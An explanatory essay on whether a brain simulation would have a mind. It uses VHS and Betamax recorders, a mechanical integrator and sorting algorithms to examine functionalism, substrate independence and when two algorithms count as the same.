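# Simulated minds and physical implementation, with the VHS and Betamax argument about algorithms

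## The question and the ideas it rests on

Philosophers disagree about whether a computer simulation of a brain would have a mind. In the usual thought experiment, a computer stores a full description of one person's brain and calculates, step by step and without error, what that brain would do next. It works out which nerve cells would fire if light struck the eye, which muscles would then contract, and what the person would report seeing. Does anyone in the simulation see something, or does the computer only produce correct information about a person who would?

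In the forum post *We are not living in a simulation*, dfranke defines a perfect simulator as one that can answer any query about the state of any point or volume in the simulated world, with each answer correct according to a mathematical model of the laws of physics. The definition doesn't specify how the simulator gets its answers. A simulation in this sense is a process that produces correct information about how another system behaves, and it may or may not share that system's properties.

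A simulation of a brain may not need to be perfect. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, assumes only that the computer replicates the brain's computational processes in fine detail, for example at the level of individual synapses (the junctions across which one nerve cell affects another). He cites estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human mind. One, scaled up from a well-understood piece of the retina, is about $10^{14}$ operations per second. Another, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, is $10^{16}$ or $10^{17}$.

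A "yes" can also be a stronger or weaker claim. The post *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* separates the claim that the simulation has the same experience as the brain from the weaker claims that it has a similar experience or some experience. Someone could reject the strongest claim and accept the weakest.

People who argue about the simulated brain often run three questions together:

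- Does a mind need any physical process at all?
- Does it need a particular kind of physical process?
- Could a brain and a computer run the same algorithm in the first place?

People play chess with wooden pieces, by post and on screens, so a game of chess needs no particular material. That leaves two other questions open: whether a legal sequence of moves that nobody has ever played, in any material, already counts as a game, and whether a grandmaster and a chess program that arrive at the same move used the same algorithm. An algorithm is a definite procedure that turns inputs into outputs by specified steps.

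The post *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* argues that a brain and a computer could share an algorithm. About 0.2% of the neurons in the human central nervous system deal at least partly with physical input and output, such as detecting light or contracting muscles. The post claims that a fast enough computer with the right program could, in principle, take over from the other 99.8% through a radio link. An opposing argument compares brains and computers with VHS and Betamax video recorders, which show the same film by incompatible means. On this view, an algorithm is tied to its mechanism, the physical parts and interactions that make a particular device work.

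### Functionalism and computational functionalism

Functionalism is the view that a state is a pain or a belief because of its role, the pattern of its causes and effects. Damage to the body causes pain, and pain causes wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. Whatever physical mechanism fills the role in a given creature is the role's realiser. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a framework for assessing consciousness in AI systems, draw a comparison with the heart: if something pumps blood, it is a heart, whether it is made of muscle, plastic or titanium.

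Functionalism differs from behaviourism, the older view that to be in a mental state is just to be disposed to behave in certain ways. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined "super-Spartans" who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. A behaviourist has to deny that they are in pain, but a functionalist can accept that they are, because something inside them still registers the damage and produces a wish for relief, even though another inner state stops them from screaming.

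Computational functionalism is the narrower view that the roles that matter are computational, so performing the right computation is sufficient for having a mind, or for being conscious. A functionalist can reject this view. For example, a biological functionalist may hold that the role of pain includes its effects on hormones and on the regulation of the body, and that processing data does not fill that role. Chandaria and colleagues attribute much confusion in the literature to writers who treat the two views as one.

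They also suspect that many computer scientists come to computational functionalism through the Church–Turing thesis. According to that thesis, a Turing machine (Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer) can compute any function that some systematic procedure can compute. This mathematical thesis leaves open whether the brain's activity is such a procedure. Concluding that a brain can be simulated requires a stronger, physical version of the thesis, according to which a Turing machine can simulate any physical system to any desired accuracy.

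Even the physical version is not enough, according to Chandaria and colleagues. Real hardware must also be able to carry out the simulation in practice, and the simulation must preserve whatever organisation mental states depend on. People have disputed the argument at each point. Roger Penrose has argued that consciousness exploits physics that no algorithm can capture, and Hava Siegelmann that networks with real-valued connection strengths could in principle compute functions beyond any Turing machine. The mainstream view is that the brain is a classical system that a computer could simulate. Max Tegmark's calculation supports this view. He estimated that quantum coherence in the brain lasts $10^{-13}$ to $10^{-20}$ seconds, while the relevant neural events take $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-1}$ seconds.

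Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that deciding whether computational functionalism is true would not settle whether a digital computer could be conscious. A computational functionalist may think that consciousness requires analog computation, and so deny that any digital machine could be conscious. Someone who rejects computational functionalism may still allow that a digital machine could be conscious, provided its hardware has certain features that do not quite count as computational.

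### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can describe any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level is what the system computes, such as putting a list of names in order. The algorithmic level is the procedure it uses. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, while merge sort splits the list, sorts the parts and merges them. The implementational level is the hardware, which might be a laptop or a person with a stack of index cards. Despite its name, computational functionalism is normally a claim about Marr's algorithmic level, not his computational one.

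Chandaria and colleagues put the levels into mathematical form. Let $S_{impl}$ be the set of fully detailed physical states, $S_{alg}$ the set of algorithmic states, and $S_{comp}$ the set of descriptions in terms of input and output alone. Then there are two maps between them:

$$g: S_{impl} \to S_{alg}, \qquad h: S_{alg} \to S_{comp}$$

Many physical states count as the same algorithmic state, and many algorithms compute the same function. Two machines in the same physical state are therefore in the same algorithmic state, but the reverse does not follow. Philosophers call this one-way dependence supervenience. The algorithm supervenes on the hardware because it cannot change unless the hardware changes.

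The dispute over the simulated brain is then about how much detail one can discard. For a computational functionalist, if $g(s) = g(s')$, then the systems in states $s$ and $s'$ do not differ in consciousness. Someone who thinks biology matters will answer that $g$ discards something on which consciousness depends.

Two systems can agree at the top level, the function they compute, but differ at the middle level, the algorithm they use to compute it. Turing proved in 1936 that his machines compute exactly the same functions as Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, a quite different formal system. Campero and colleagues stress that this means the two match the same inputs to the same outputs, not that they use the same method, though one can emulate the other. So a computer could reproduce every output of a brain and still run a different algorithm. Campero and colleagues find the same ambiguity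 within computational functionalism. On a reading that goes back to Turing, computing the right functions is enough, while for David Chalmers, Gualtiero Piccinini and others the method also matters. Philosophers also disagree about what makes two physical processes runs of the same method.

Another question is how much of the brain's physical detail the relevant program includes. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* distinguishes two versions of computational functionalism. On the "practical" version, a description more abstract than biophysics is enough, while on the "theoretical" version, the program may involve every physical degree of freedom in the brain.

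### Medium independence, multiple realisability and substrate independence

A process is medium-independent if the relations among its variables define it, whatever those variables are made of. Sorting is medium-independent because it requires only items that have some order and a way of rearranging them, so the items can be voltages or cards. Digestion is not, because it is by definition the chemical breakdown of food.

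Campero and colleagues treat some degree of medium independence as part of the meaning of "computational", though how much depends on one's theory of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. Timing is a hard case because standard models of digital computation count steps and ignore how long each one takes. If correct timing were part of a brain's task, its computation would not be medium-independent in the usual sense. Campero and colleagues think we would then need a richer notion of computation, but would not have to give up the computational view.

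Multiple realisability is the claim that different kinds of physical mechanism can produce one kind of state, such as pain. Human and octopus pain are a disputed example. Substrate independence is the stronger claim that the material does not matter at all, provided that it supports the right organisation. Two sufficiently different mechanisms that both produced pain would establish multiple realisability for pain. Substrate independence covers every material that can support the right organisation, so it would be refuted by a single material that did so without producing pain. Chandaria and colleagues, following the philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, therefore warn that evidence for multiple realisability is not by itself evidence for substrate independence.

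Much of the debate about simulated minds starts from Bostrom's statement of the idea. He supposes that mental states can supervene on any of "a broad class of physical substrates", and that silicon processors could belong to it. His argument requires only that a computer running a suitable program would in fact be conscious, not that this is a necessary truth. He grants that neurotransmitters and other chemicals smaller than a synapse play a role in thought, but assumes that they affect experience only through their influence on the brain's computational activity.

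dfranke, who rejects the idea, gives a fair one-line version of it in a comment on two devices that both compute the logical operation AND: as far as consciousness is concerned, their physical side effects do not matter, and the computation they share is all that does.

Physicalism, the view that everything concrete is physical or depends wholly on the physical, does not settle whether consciousness is independent of its physical substrate. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) notes that integrated information theory, usually counted as a physicalist theory, ties consciousness to a specific physical causal structure that standard computers lack. Substrate independence also has support from a non-physicalist position, which the paper calls Biological Platonism and connects with the biologist Michael Levin.

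### Mind, intelligence and consciousness

Having a mind, the broadest notion here, means having mental states such as beliefs, memories, perceptions or pains. Intelligence is the capacity to solve problems and pursue goals. Most of the difficulty comes from what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to taste chocolate or scrape a knee.

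Chandaria and colleagues distinguish phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness and self-consciousness. A system has access consciousness when information is available to it for reasoning, report and the control of action. Self-consciousness is the awareness of oneself as the subject of experience. A program might have the right information available, and even model itself, without settling whether it feels anything.

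Most of the dispute about simulated minds is about consciousness, because intelligence is much less contentious. One commenter on *We are not living in a simulation* argued that intelligence is substrate-independent by definition: a simulated brain could design an aeroplane or prove Pythagoras's theorem, and we can describe both achievements without mentioning neurons. dfranke accepts this and is willing to call even a spam filter intelligent, but denies that a simulator made of silicon chips would feel what a human feels.

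If a simulated person is conscious, and especially if they can suffer, there is a strong case for counting their interests in decisions to run, alter or delete the program. If the simulation is not conscious, protecting it could divert resources from people and animals who do suffer.

The main positions can be put briefly:

- The algorithm suffices: Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, works from the hypothesis that consciousness is a "substrate-free functional property" of certain computational systems.
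- The physical realiser matters too: for dfranke, a machine that experiences the way a human does "must have the form of a human brain", and a correct calculation of what such a brain would do is not enough.
- No physical process is needed: the mathematics alone would sustain the simulated person, an idea that contributors to *Does the simulation argument even need simulations?* connect with Tegmark's Ultimate Ensemble, in which every mathematical structure exists.

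## VHS and Betamax recorders

Sony launched its Betamax home video recorder in 1975, and JVC launched VHS a year later. Both machines could record a broadcast and play it back later, but neither could play the other's cassettes. The comparison with brains and computers draws on both facts, and how much it proves about algorithms depends on which differences between the machines one counts.

### How the decks recorded a broadcast

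Video signals contain far higher frequencies than sound, and a magnetic tape can hold them only if the recording head moves along it at several metres per second. A two-hour VHS cassette contains about 247 metres of tape, so a fixed head would use it all in about a minute or less. Both formats avoided this problem by moving the head as well as the tape. The half-inch-wide tape moves slowly past a drum that carries the heads and spins about 30 times per second. The tape wraps around the drum at a slant, so each head writes a diagonal track across the tape. Each turn of the drum records one full frame of the picture.

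The speed of the heads along the tape, called the writing speed, depends mostly on the size of the drum. SMPTE's *Video Recording* (1998), a standard from the Society of Motion Picture and Television Engineers, specifies a VHS drum 62 mm across and a tape speed of 33.35 mm per second. The drum turns 29.97 times per second and the tape moves in the same direction as the heads, so the writing speed is

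$$\pi \times 62\ \text{mm} \times 29.97\ \text{s}^{-1} - 33.35\ \text{mm/s} \approx 5.80\ \text{m/s}$$

Betamax had a larger drum and a writing speed of about 6.9 m/s. Sony's later Video 8 format wrote at only 3.1 m/s, which *video on magnetic tape* (2015) attributes to its small 40 mm drum.

Both formats saved tape by leaving no gap between neighbouring tracks, so a head could easily pick up some of the wrong track. They reduced this interference by tilting the heads a few degrees in opposite directions. A head reads high frequencies well only from a track written at the same tilt, and the tracks on either side were written at the opposite tilt.

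The formats differed in most of the details. These are the figures for decks built for American television:

| | VHS | Betamax |
|---|---|---|
| Cassette | 187 × 103 × 25 mm | 156 × 96 × 25 mm |
| Path of the tape inside the deck | Roughly an M | Roughly the Greek letter β |
| Tape speed | 33.35 mm/s in standard mode | 40, 20 or 13.3 mm/s, depending on the mode |
| Drum diameter | 62 mm | About 74 mm, working back from the writing speed |
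| Writing speed | 5.80 m/s | About 6.9 m/s |
| How the deck detects the end of the tape | Light shines through a clear strip | A metallic strip stops an oscillator |
| Horizontal detail | About 240 lines | About 250 lines at the fastest speed, 240 at the next |

The formats also differed in their encodings, the conventions by which physical states stand for values. Both used the frequency of a recorded signal to represent the brightness of the picture, but they used different frequencies. They also recorded colour and high-quality sound differently. According to Palsite's *Betamax the Better Format*, an enthusiasts' page, Betamax added a reference signal for colour that VHS lacked. Its hi-fi sound used carriers (steady signals whose frequency the sound varies) at 1.44 and 2.10 MHz. The sound could shift them by 500 kHz, compared with 150 kHz on VHS.

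A compatibility table on the VideoPreservation Website lists VHS tapes for VHS machines only, and Beta tapes for Beta machines only. The cassettes were different sizes, but a Betamax tape would not play correctly on a VHS deck even if a technician wound it into a VHS shell. The tape is the right width, but the deck would pull it along at the wrong speed. The tracks have the wrong length and angle for the VHS deck's smaller drum, so the heads would drift from one track into the next. The tilt of the heads doesn't match either, which would weaken the signal further, and the deck's circuits would decode the frequencies they received incorrectly. Each format had a published standard that fixed these quantities. The Betamax standard, IEC (1983), from the International Electrotechnical Commission, has separate clauses for tape speed, drum diameter, head angle and track layout.

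### The argument from the two decks

The argument has no standard text. A reconstruction runs as follows:

1. A VHS deck and a Betamax deck yield the same picture from the same broadcast.
2. A deck's mechanism and format fix what it does, step by step.
3. The two decks have different mechanisms and formats.
4. So the decks share a result but no algorithm.
5. Likewise, a brain and a computer that behave alike need not share an algorithm.
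6. So whatever depends on the algorithm, which may include consciousness, need not carry over from the brain to the computer.

A comment under *We are not living in a simulation*, apparently by dfranke, makes a similar case without the video recorders. Any machine equivalent to a Turing machine can run some program that sorts a list, but the commenter sees no guarantee that it can run quicksort, one particular method of sorting. The commenter then argues that people who think experiences are computations must either specify a particular machine, which defines the algorithm by its physical implementation, or talk only about inputs and outputs.

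This dilemma leaves out the ordinary way of describing an algorithm. Textbooks describe quicksort as picking an item, putting the smaller items on one side of it and the larger ones on the other, and then doing the same to each side. This description is much more specific than "it sorts", but it mentions no hardware, and a person can follow it with index cards.

The reconstructed argument is easier to defend because it concludes only that a brain and a computer could use different methods, as bubble sort and merge sort do. The claim that an algorithm is tied to its mechanism is much stronger. It implies that a brain and a computer could not share an algorithm even if engineers built the computer to copy the brain's steps.

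The two decks give little support to the bigger claim, because Sony and JVC were not trying to copy each other's steps. Each company found its own way to build a recorder that worked with an ordinary television. By contrast, the computer in the usual thought experiment calculates what every neuron does next, as well as what the person says. A closer parallel would be a computer that took the raw signal from a Betamax deck's heads and did the rest of the deck's processing in software, one stage at a time.

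Someone who calls the two decks incompatible could mean that they use different encodings, that they run different algorithms, or that their physical effects are part of what matters. Each claim needs its own evidence.

### If only the encodings differ

People could copy a film from VHS to Betamax by connecting two decks with a cable. The VHS deck turned the magnetic pattern on its tape into an ordinary video signal, and the Betamax deck recorded that signal on its tape in its own encoding. Some Betamax owners had reason to do this because Sony's Betamovie camcorder could only record, while VHS camcorders could also play back. They could film on VHS and copy the footage to Betamax.

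Content can therefore, in principle, move from one medium to another even if their encodings are incompatible, as long as it is translated. A brain and a computer could use different codes for the same information, just as VHS and Betamax tapes do.

Translation requires enough capacity in the receiving format, though. A late version of Betamax recorded up to 500 lines of horizontal detail, and a copy on an ordinary VHS tape would lose about half of them. The two decks also shared a common signal, because their designers had built both to work with existing television sets. Nobody designed brains and computers to share a signal, so to translate a brain's state, scientists would have to find out which of its physical features carry information and how much detail to keep. They may never manage it, but that would be a failure of knowledge or engineering and would not show that the brain's algorithm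 can run only in a brain.

### If the algorithms differ

A defender of the argument can accept all this and reply that copying a film transfers the tape's content, not the procedure a deck uses to play it. This leaves open whether VHS and Betamax decks follow different procedures.

In outline, VHS and Betamax decks follow the same steps. Each draws out the tape, spins the drum, reads the tracks with alternate heads, recovers the brightness and colour, and sends a video signal to the television. A more detailed description shows differences. Some are only in numbers, such as the speed of the tape, but others look like differences in method. American Betamax decks fitted hi-fi sound into a gap between the frequencies for colour and those for brightness, so the same heads could record sound and picture together. VHS decks used an extra pair of heads to write the sound first, and then wrote the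 picture on top of it.

If this counts as a difference in algorithm, it doesn't match the division between VHS and Betamax. European television signals left too little room between colour and brightness for the extra carriers, so Sony's European Betamax decks also used separate heads and wrote the picture over the sound. In this respect, they were more like VHS decks than like American Betamax decks.

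Mechanism and format can also vary independently. Sony changed the recording mechanism and the timing of the signal to make the Betamovie camcorder small enough, but the camcorder still produced standard tapes that any ordinary Betamax deck could play. Conversely, American and European VHS cassettes were physically identical but carried incompatible signals.

Step 2 of the argument, that mechanism and format determine what a deck does, is easiest to defend if "what a deck does" includes every physical detail. But by that standard, two VHS decks from different manufacturers also run different algorithms, and so do any two human brains. A commenter on dfranke's follow-up post, *Eight questions for computationalists*, likewise argues that if the program for consciousness included very fine detail, it would be hard to explain how people with different brains and lives could all be conscious.

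The defender therefore needs a standard by which two human brains can share an algorithm but a brain and a computer cannot. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed tests for when two processes run the same algorithm, but the example of the tape decks gives us no way to choose among them.

Even with such a standard, the defender would still have to show that the difference in algorithm affects the mind. In *Eight questions for computationalists*, dfranke asks whether consciousness depends only on the function computed or also on the intermediate steps. Several people who replied thought the steps matter. One gave the example of a psychopath who imitates emotions perfectly, and so behaves like everyone else while something very different goes on inside. Another pointed out that you can learn that a ball is round by looking at it or by touching it, and that the two feel different,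 but added that some different algorithms might still be equivalent with respect to consciousness.

The examples suggest that some differences in algorithm affect experience, but they don't show that all of them do. If Betamax and VHS decks differ only as two spreadsheets with different sorting methods do, a functionalist can dismiss the difference as irrelevant to experience.

In another reply, a commenter questions whether the choice between functions and algorithms matters much in practice. A person's outputs include long, detailed talk about their own consciousness, and the commenter finds it implausible that a different algorithm could produce all of this without sharing the relevant features. The obvious counterexample is a giant look-up table, which stores an answer for every possible input and does almost no processing. But a table that could stand in for a human mind would be larger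 than the visible universe, as another commenter notes. So the argument may hold for any machine people could build, even if not for every possible machine. It still rests on a judgement about plausibility, and nobody has proved that matching outputs require matching internal features.

### If the physical effects matter

As a running deck processes a signal, it also magnetises the tape's coating, warms up and hums. A mind may depend on physical effects of the brain as the warmth depends on the motor, in which case translating codes or copying steps would not be enough to reproduce it. *Four Doors* (2015), a post on a personal blog, distinguishes between result and process. An algorithm can calculate consciousness if it is the result of a process, but if consciousness lies in the process itself, getting the right result by "starkly different processes" does not help.

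In *We are not living in a simulation*, dfranke gives an example of what this view would require. A computer simulates the synaptic activity in a human brain, and a cable connects it to millions of tiny spark plugs, one for each dendrite (a branch on which a neuron receives signals), arranged in the shape of a brain. The program fires the plugs in the order in which it predicts that the synapses would fire. If synaptic firing were all that mattered, dfranke argues, the array of plugs would have experiences like a human's, but a computer that only worked out which plugs to fire would not. (dfranke suspects that real spark plugs would be too crude.)

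A commenter objected that the plugs send nothing back to the computer. If someone unplugged the cable, the simulated person would go on describing their experiences in exactly the same words, so the experiences in the plugs would play no part in producing those words. dfranke answered that predicting an effect is different from causing it, and that a simulator can predict what a spark would do without any spark. This explains how the computer gets the words right, but it also means that the simulated person's words are no evidence about whether anything is felt. A defender of the view needs some other evidence that the sparks matter.

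The defender also has to say which physical effects count. This is easy for video recorders, because designers and buyers care about the picture and not the hum. Pruss (2021) points out that whether two sorting computers perform the same computation depends on what counts as an output, and that a user may treat speed and heat as matters of convenience. Evolved brains had no designer or user to decide what counts as an output, so Pruss thinks it far from clear what "the same computation" means for them. Functionalists and their opponents therefore both need an argument for whether the brain's heat and chemistry are like the recorder's hum or like its picture.

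A critic of computational views quoted in *only what is alive can be conscious* argues that "only sequence matters" in a computation, whereas living brains work in continuous time and must constantly resist decay. Timing matters in a tape deck too, because a deck that turns its drum at the wrong speed doesn't produce a proper picture. But VHS and Betamax decks both deliver about 30 frames per second, using different drums and different tape speeds. If correct timing were all that a mind needed beyond the right computation, a different mechanism could supply it. To rule out other mechanisms, the critic would also need the claim about living systems resisting decay, which the comparison with tape decks doesn't address.

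### The film, the tape, the deck and the playing

The same example can support the opposite conclusion. A film survives the move from VHS to Betamax, so perhaps a mind could survive a move from a brain to a computer. One commenter on *We are not living in a simulation* argues that a Shakespeare sonnet is the same sonnet in pencil, ink or a skywriter's smoke, and asks why the same experience couldn't occur in different media.

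dfranke replied that the reader's experience of the poem would depend on the medium, and pointed to a counterexample. If a surgeon replaced the two hemispheres of your brain with two apples, the number of objects in your skull would stay the same, but you would clearly be worse off. Almost any change of medium preserves something. Someone who compares the mind to a film has to show that what the change preserves is the mind, and that depends on which part of the video example a mind resembles.

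Memories are perhaps the part of the mind most like a film. A film is a sequence of images and sounds that many tapes can hold, and we can likewise ask what a memory is about without asking how the brain stores it. But a film exists even when nobody plays it, and it runs the same way every time. A mind responds to what happens, so a person who hears a different question gives a different answer. (Whether a fixed recording of a brain's activity could be conscious is disputed.)

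A tape is a particular object, so burning one tape of a film leaves a second tape of it unharmed. The connections between your neurons are like a tape in this way, and they also last through dreamless sleep, when you still have your memories and beliefs but presumably no experiences. A tape is therefore a reasonable model for what you retain while asleep, but a poor one for consciousness.

Like a brain and unlike the film, the deck responds to what people do to it. It pauses when someone presses a button, and would have shown a different picture if someone had put in a different tape. However, any working VHS deck can play any VHS tape of the right television standard, whereas nobody can load one person's memories into another person's brain. The connections between neurons both store memories and process signals, so a brain has no clean division between tape and deck.

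Consciousness seems most like the playing, because it is a process that can stop and start again while the brain stays in place. A commenter in the same thread compares a living brain to a computer running its program, and a dead one to a computer that isn't.

The playing of a film can be described in two ways. One is that the right images appear in the right order and at the right speed, which both VHS and Betamax decks achieve. The other is that magnetic heads cross particular tracks at 5.80 m/s, which happens only in the VHS deck. A functionalist will choose the first kind of description for consciousness, and someone who thinks the physical realiser matters will choose one closer to the second, but comparing the decks does not show who is right.

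People choose the description of a machine that suits their purposes. In the discussion of *Eight questions for computationalists*, one person says that an emulator, a program that imitates other hardware, reproduces the Commodore 64 home computer because playing an old game feels the same on both. Another replies that this is true for the player, but that an engineer studying how the original machine works would find the emulator useless. A conscious mind is different because it does not exist for the benefit of observers, so a simulated person might satisfy everyone watching the screen and still feel nothing.

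## A mechanical integrator and a heap of pebbles

Finding the area under a curve is a better test of whether an algorithm can move from one medium to another than comparing tape decks, because it is hard to say what a tape deck's algorithm is. A person can find the area with a mechanical integrator or a heap of pebbles, and in both cases we can write down exactly what happens.

### Two ways to find an area

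In a ball-and-disk integrator, a disk turns at a constant speed. A ball on the disk moves so that its distance from the centre stays proportional to the value of a function, $f(t)$. The ball presses against a roller and turns it.

The device relies on the fact that a turning disk moves faster near its rim than near its centre. If the disk turns at $\omega$ radians per second, its surface at distance $r$ from the centre moves at speed $\omega r$. The ball passes this speed on to the roller, which has radius $R$ and therefore turns at $\omega r / R$ radians per second. With $r = k f(t)$, the roller's total turn by time $T$ is

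$$\frac{\omega k}{R}\int_0^T f(t)\,dt$$

This is the area under the curve, multiplied by a constant that depends only on the machine's construction and the disk's speed. Maley's *Analog Computation and Representation* (2020) describes a simplified version with a second, upright disk in place of the ball and roller. If the upright disk crosses the centre, it turns backwards, so negative values subtract from the total. Vannevar Bush's differential analyzer, a mechanical computer of the 1930s, linked integrators together to solve equations about rates of change.

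Take $f(t) = 2t$ from $t = 0$ to $t = 3$. Suppose the disk turns at one radian per second, the roller has a radius of 1 cm, and the ball's distance from the centre in centimetres equals $f(t)$. The ball starts at the centre and moves steadily outwards until it is 6 cm away. Meanwhile the roller turns through 9 radians, or about 1.4 full turns, and 9 is the correct area. (In a real device the ball would slip a little.)

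Someone with pebbles can divide the three seconds into steps of 0.5, take the value of the function at the start of each step, and multiply it by 0.5. If each pebble stands for 0.5, the heaps contain 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 pebbles. The total is 15 pebbles, or 7.5, which is too low because the method ignores the function's rise during each step. With steps of 0.1, and pebbles that each stand for 0.02, there are thirty heaps and 435 pebbles, or 8.7.

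For steps of length $h$, the total is $9 - 3h$. Shorter steps reduce the error but never eliminate it, and the number of pebbles grows quickly. Steps of 0.001 take about 4.5 million pebbles and give 8.997.

The error comes from using the value at the start of each step, not from the pebbles. If the person uses the value at the middle of each step instead, the total is exactly 9, even with steps of 0.5. (This works for any straight line, but not for most curves.) A laptop that uses the starting values with steps of 0.5 also gets 7.5.

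Besides giving similar results, the integrator and the pebbles both keep a running total. After $t$ seconds, the roller has turned $t^2$ radians, while the pebble total at the end of a step is $t^2 - ht$. With steps of 0.5 seconds, the totals after two seconds are 4 and 3. The states therefore correspond roughly at the end of each step, but only the roller passes through every value in between. The person with the pebbles also multiplies and counts. Nothing in the integrator does either, because the geometry of the disk takes the place of multiplication.

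An operator could make the integrator copy the pebbles by holding the ball still for half a second at the correct distance for the start of each step, then quickly moving it outwards to the next distance. Over successive steps, the roller would turn by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 radians, and its total would match the pebble total after every step. The integrator can therefore follow the stepwise procedure, although a heap of pebbles can't follow the continuous one.

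### An argument about substrate independence

A participant on the forum LessWrong used this example to argue that computation is not always substrate-independent. You can't build a ball-and-disk integrator out of pebbles, and although a Turing machine made of pebbles can integrate a function, it does so by "a very different computation". The participant concluded that even people who think certain computations are sufficient for consciousness need a further argument that a brain and its simulation run similar enough algorithms. Replacing neurons one by one with artificial parts that do the same local job might, the participant thought, supply that argument.

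Another participant replied that an emulation with enough detail must run the same algorithm, because that is what "enough" means. But the participant also thought consciousness might depend on the substrate even if computation does not, so a good emulation might still not be conscious.

A heap of pebbles can't form a mechanical integrator, because loose pebbles have no rigid surface that could turn at a steady speed. This is consistent with substrate independence, which covers only materials that support the right organisation. Many other materials do support it, and Maley (2021), in *The Physicality of Representation*, mentions steel, aluminium and even oak.

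The reply about detail is true by definition, but it leaves open how much detail is enough, or whether any amount would be. With smaller steps the pebble total becomes more accurate, but the person is just adding up more heaps. So an emulation can get closer to the right answer without its method getting any closer to the original's.

A different kind of detail does bring the methods closer. A computer program could track the disk's angle, the ball's position and the roller's angle, updating all three every thousandth of a second. Its states would then match the integrator's at every update, apart from small errors. Whether this is the same algorithm depends on whether the moments between updates matter, and on whether the program's arithmetic between updates counts as part of the procedure. Neither participant gave a standard for when two algorithms are the same, though both needed one.

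### Standards for "the same algorithm"

By the loosest standard, two algorithms are equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Algorithms, equivalence of* starts from this standard and notes that one can also compare the history of the computation.

Under the loose standard, bubble sort and merge sort are the same algorithm, and *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) rejects that standard as too coarse. At the other extreme, two programs express the same algorithm only if their code is identical. Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, takes a position between these extremes and defines an algorithm as a class of programs that are "essentially the same".

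Sorting the list 3, 1, 4, 2 shows what the stricter standards have to capture. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and moves each one left until it is in the right place among those before it. Merge sort puts each pair in order and then merges the pairs. The list changes as follows:

| Stage | Insertion sort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 3, 1, 4, 2 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 1, 3, 4, 2 |
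| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 2 (the 4 stays where it is) | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

On this list, both methods compare the same five pairs of numbers, but in a different order. The difference is clearer with other lists. On a list already in order, insertion sort needs three comparisons and merge sort needs four. On a list in reverse order, insertion sort needs six and merge sort still needs four. A standard for when two methods are the same must therefore cover what would happen with other inputs, not just what happens in one run.

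One such standard requires a state-by-state mapping. We pair each state of one process with a state of the other, so that whenever one process moves to its next state, the other moves to the state paired with it. If $m$ is the pairing and $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the rules that take each process to its next state, then for every state $s$

$$m(T_A(s)) = T_B(m(s))$$

If we pair each list with the identical list, insertion sort and merge sort fail this test at stage 2. (How much freedom we should have in choosing the pairs is a separate problem, connected with what fixes which computation a device performs.)

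The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they have the same inputs and outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. A basic operation is one the system carries out directly, without a further procedure. Strongly equivalent systems can still run on different hardware. Pylyshyn wanted to test models of human thought, where nobody can read the program, so he looked for indirect evidence, such as how response times grow as a problem gets harder. Timing alone could also distinguish the two sorting methods, because reversing an ordered list slows insertion sort but not merge sort.

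Mathematicians have proposed more formal accounts. Yiannis Moschovakis identifies an algorithm with a system of recursive equations, and treats a machine that computes the solution as an implementation of it. For merge sort, the main equation defines the sorted form of any list longer than one item as the merger of its two sorted halves. The equation doesn't specify which half to sort first, so machines that sort the halves in different orders can implement the same algorithm.

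Yuri Gurevich instead describes an algorithm by its possible states, its starting states and the rule that leads from each state to the next. Two algorithms are behaviourally equivalent if all three are the same. This standard is strict, but it ignores what happens within a step. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in an earlier paper also called *When are two algorithms the same?*, compare a program that looks up only seven values as it works through a tree of yes-or-no questions with a far longer program that looks up the answers to all 63 questions. If each program does all its work in a single step, the two are behaviourally equivalent. Telling them apart requires describing them in finer steps.

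Moschovakis and Gurevich don't mention what a machine is made of in their accounts of algorithms. On either account, the same algorithm can in principle run in a different medium, as long as the equations or the transitions stay the same.

### Why one standard may not be enough

Blass and colleagues argue that no single equivalence relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm", partly because competent people disagree about when two algorithms are the same. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two others. The usual modern version divides repeatedly and keeps the remainder. Starting with 48 and 18, it divides 48 by 18 to leave 12, 18 by 12 to leave 6, and 12 by 6 to leave 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. This is slower and requires no division, but mathematicians generally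 call both versions Euclid's algorithm.

The choice of medium can even hide the difference between the two versions. Blass and colleagues note that repeated subtraction is the natural way to divide on a Turing machine that represents numbers by rows of strokes, and the two versions can then become the same program. The same would happen with pebbles. Someone who divides 48 pebbles by 18 takes away 18 at a time until fewer than 18 are left, and Euclid's version already requires those steps.

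The answer also depends on what someone wants the algorithm for. Suppose one calculation uses the result of another. A program can store the whole intermediate result, which takes memory, or recompute each piece whenever it needs it, which takes time. On a device with very little memory, it makes sense to treat these as different algorithms. If memory and time are both plentiful, the difference may be just an implementation detail.

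An equivalence relation also has to be transitive, so if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C. Blass sorts his students' exam papers by dividing the pile into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion and merging the results. With one big stack, this would be insertion sort, and with stacks of a single paper it would be merge sort. A small change in stack size doesn't seem to produce a new algorithm, but enough small changes turn one method into the other.

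With four numbers, the chain goes from one stack of four to two stacks of two, then to four stacks of one. The last step hardly changes anything, because inserting one number next to another and merging two stacks of one each take a single comparison.

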